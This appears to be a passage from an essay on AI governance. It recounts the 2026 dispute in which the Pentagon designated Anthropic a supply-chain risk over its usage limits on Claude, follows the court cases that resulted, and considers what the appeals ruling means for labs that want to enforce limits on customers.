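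An independent evaluator or regulator would therefore have to decide when the condition applied, and the supplier would only carry out the decision. Every large supplier would need the same condition, or labs would move their riskiest work to one without it. Suppliers have little reason to agree on such terms by themselves, and competition law might make it risky for them to try, so a government would probably have to require the condition. That government could also use its power over suppliers for purposes unrelated to safety.

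### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government used its power over contractors to punish Anthropic for keeping its own limits on how its models could be used. Anthropic had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and the military was using Claude on classified networks. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow any lawful use.

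The Pentagon said that it had no plans for either forbidden use, and objected to a private company deciding what the military could do within the law. The concern is a version of hold-up, because once the armed forces have built Claude into their systems, a company that can refuse a request during a crisis has great power over them. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do with data about ordinary people.

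Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept. If it refused, he could declare the company a supply-chain risk, or try to compel it under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei refused and pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

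On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do commercial business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred Amazon, Google and Microsoft from supplying Anthropic, cutting off most of its compute. The formal notice in March was much narrower. Anthropic read it as covering only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon. The three cloud companies continued to offer Claude to their other customers.

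OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, a letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen their limits (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). OpenAI kept its agreement, and Google later allowed nearly any use. The signatories had asked the labs to act together for the same reason as those who signed *Pacing the Frontier*: when one lab refuses a customer and another accepts, the first lab loses the business and the customer still gets what it wants.

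Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In August the California court found that one of the two designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood as of mid-November.

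Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in the same week that it refused to lift its limits on military use. The theory suggests a reason for the difference. By the autumn, the $200 million contract was worth little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue, whereas a pause could cost billions a month. Everyone would also have noticed at once if Anthropic had given in to a public ultimatum. Keeping the limits even brought some reward, since Claude became the top free app in Apple's US store that weekend. However, when Amodei refused, the government was threatening much greater damage than the loss of one contract, and he couldn't have known how narrow the final designation would be.

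Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who study law and business, offer another explanation for Anthropic's refusal in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). OpenAI can present a military contract as an investment whose profits will help its Foundation pay for medical research. Anthropic's trust doesn't take profits to spend on charity, so the company has to justify such a contract by its mission of developing AI safely. The argument is plausible, but the founders' personal convictions would explain the refusal equally well, and there is no public sign that the trust had to intervene.

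The appeals court's ruling makes it harder for any lab to bind its customers to its limits. To enforce those limits, the lab has to keep some control over the model after selling access, such as the ability to refuse certain requests or withdraw the service. The government successfully argued that this control made Anthropic a risky supplier. A lab could reassure the military by handing over an unrestricted copy of the weights, but it would then have no practical way to stop a use it had forbidden.
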